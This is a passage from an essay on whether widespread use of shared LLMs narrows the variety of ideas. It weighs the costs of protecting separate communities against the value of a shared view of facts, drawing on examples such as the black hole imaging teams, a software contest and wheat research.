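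The teams weren't completely separated. *Coloring Black Holes* (2026) notes that they could see scores showing how similar their images were. *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2022) raises a stronger objection. It argues that all the teams expected a ring of about that size and that gaps in the data tended to produce one. Whether or not this is right about the ring, delayed exchange doesn't prevent teams that start with the same expectation from making the same mistake, and a shared LLM could supply that expectation.

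Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *'Open' Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, tested how the timing of sharing affected a computational biology software contest with 733 participants (a figure from their 2013 working paper, *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results*). When competitors shared their work during the contest, they improved known approaches efficiently but tried fewer new ones. When they shared it only at the end, more people entered, and they worked harder and tried more approaches, but they put considerable effort into inferior ones. Sharing early is therefore likely to be better when a good approach already exists, and sharing late when nobody has found one.

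Institutions could also protect communities that choose a different tool or none. A ministry could let each agricultural college make its own choice, for example. Nguyen and colleagues' measure of variety shows why a minority can matter. It is the average difference between two works chosen at random. If a share $x$ of people use a common tool, it equals

$$D = (1-x)^2 D_0 + x^2 D_1 + 2x(1-x)D_{01}$$

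where $D_0$ is the average difference between two works made without the tool, $D_1$ between two made with it, and $D_{01}$ between one of each. Suppose these are 1, 0.8 and 1.1. If everybody uses the tool, variety is 0.8. If one person in ten does without it, variety is about 0.86, so a tenth of the people recover more than a quarter of what was lost. This is arithmetic about a mixture, and it doesn't show that the minority's work is any good. Zhong and colleagues' simulations give a further reason to protect such groups, since boundaries sometimes let a better way of using AI spread.

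Communities may not need separate models to keep their own ideas. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, 84 of the 228 non-native speakers who used AI chose to work with it in their own language and translate at the end. Their metaphors were slightly more varied than those of the non-native speakers who used English with the same model. The difference was small, and people chose the language themselves, so this is weak evidence that a community's own language and training can preserve differences if its members first form their ideas using them.

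### What separation costs

All these institutional measures make some people work without the best information available. Suppose the ecologists find a treatment that saves 100,000 tonnes of wheat a year, and a rule delays its spread by two years. Farmers lose 200,000 tonnes because of the delay. If the delay also raises the chance of finding a treatment twice as good by ten percentage points, and farmers would use that treatment for 30 years, the expected gain is 300,000 tonnes. If it raises the chance by only five points, the expected gain is 150,000 tonnes and the delay does more harm than good. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely in advance, and farmers lose crops during the delay whether or not anyone finds a better treatment.

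Separation can also preserve false beliefs. A community that avoids the common models, or builds its own to agree with it, would miss corrections like those in Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories. It is hard to protect only the deserving communities, because a neglected good idea can look like a failed one for decades, as the bacterial theory of ulcers did for about thirty years.

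The political risks are greater when communities have to make decisions together. If two regions use models that give different answers about whether a vaccine works, the disease will still cross the border. Rival national models would also make it easier for governments to control what their citizens learn. Europe's division protected dissenting scholars, but it also came with centuries of war.

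### Shared facts and rival programmes

These drawbacks are the main reason to accept some loss of variety in return for a shared view of facts, which Matthews hopes LLMs can provide. Voters who disagree about whether a fungicide kills bees can't sensibly debate how many bees a better harvest is worth. Some variety also has little value. Wheat research, for example, would lose nothing if the last people who denied the fungus existed changed their minds.

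Those who want rival communities can accept this and reply that people can agree on facts without agreeing on what to do next. Breeders and ecologists can accept the same harvest figures and still favor different treatments. Religious and secular families can accept the same birth statistics and raise their children differently. The black hole teams had the same data but interpreted them separately, and the scholars of the Republic of Letters read each other's results while working for rival patrons.

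The reply is convincing for observations, but less so for general claims. "Bacteria cannot live in the stomach" passed for a fact, and agreement on it closed off a research programme. Communities would need to share their measurements but remain free to dispute what they mean, and in a new field it may be hard to separate measurement from interpretation. LLMs make this harder because a single answer often contains both. Breeders and ecologists can still disagree if a chatbot gives them the results of each other's trials, but if it also recommends the same next trial to both, they may stop disagreeing before anyone has tested the alternative.
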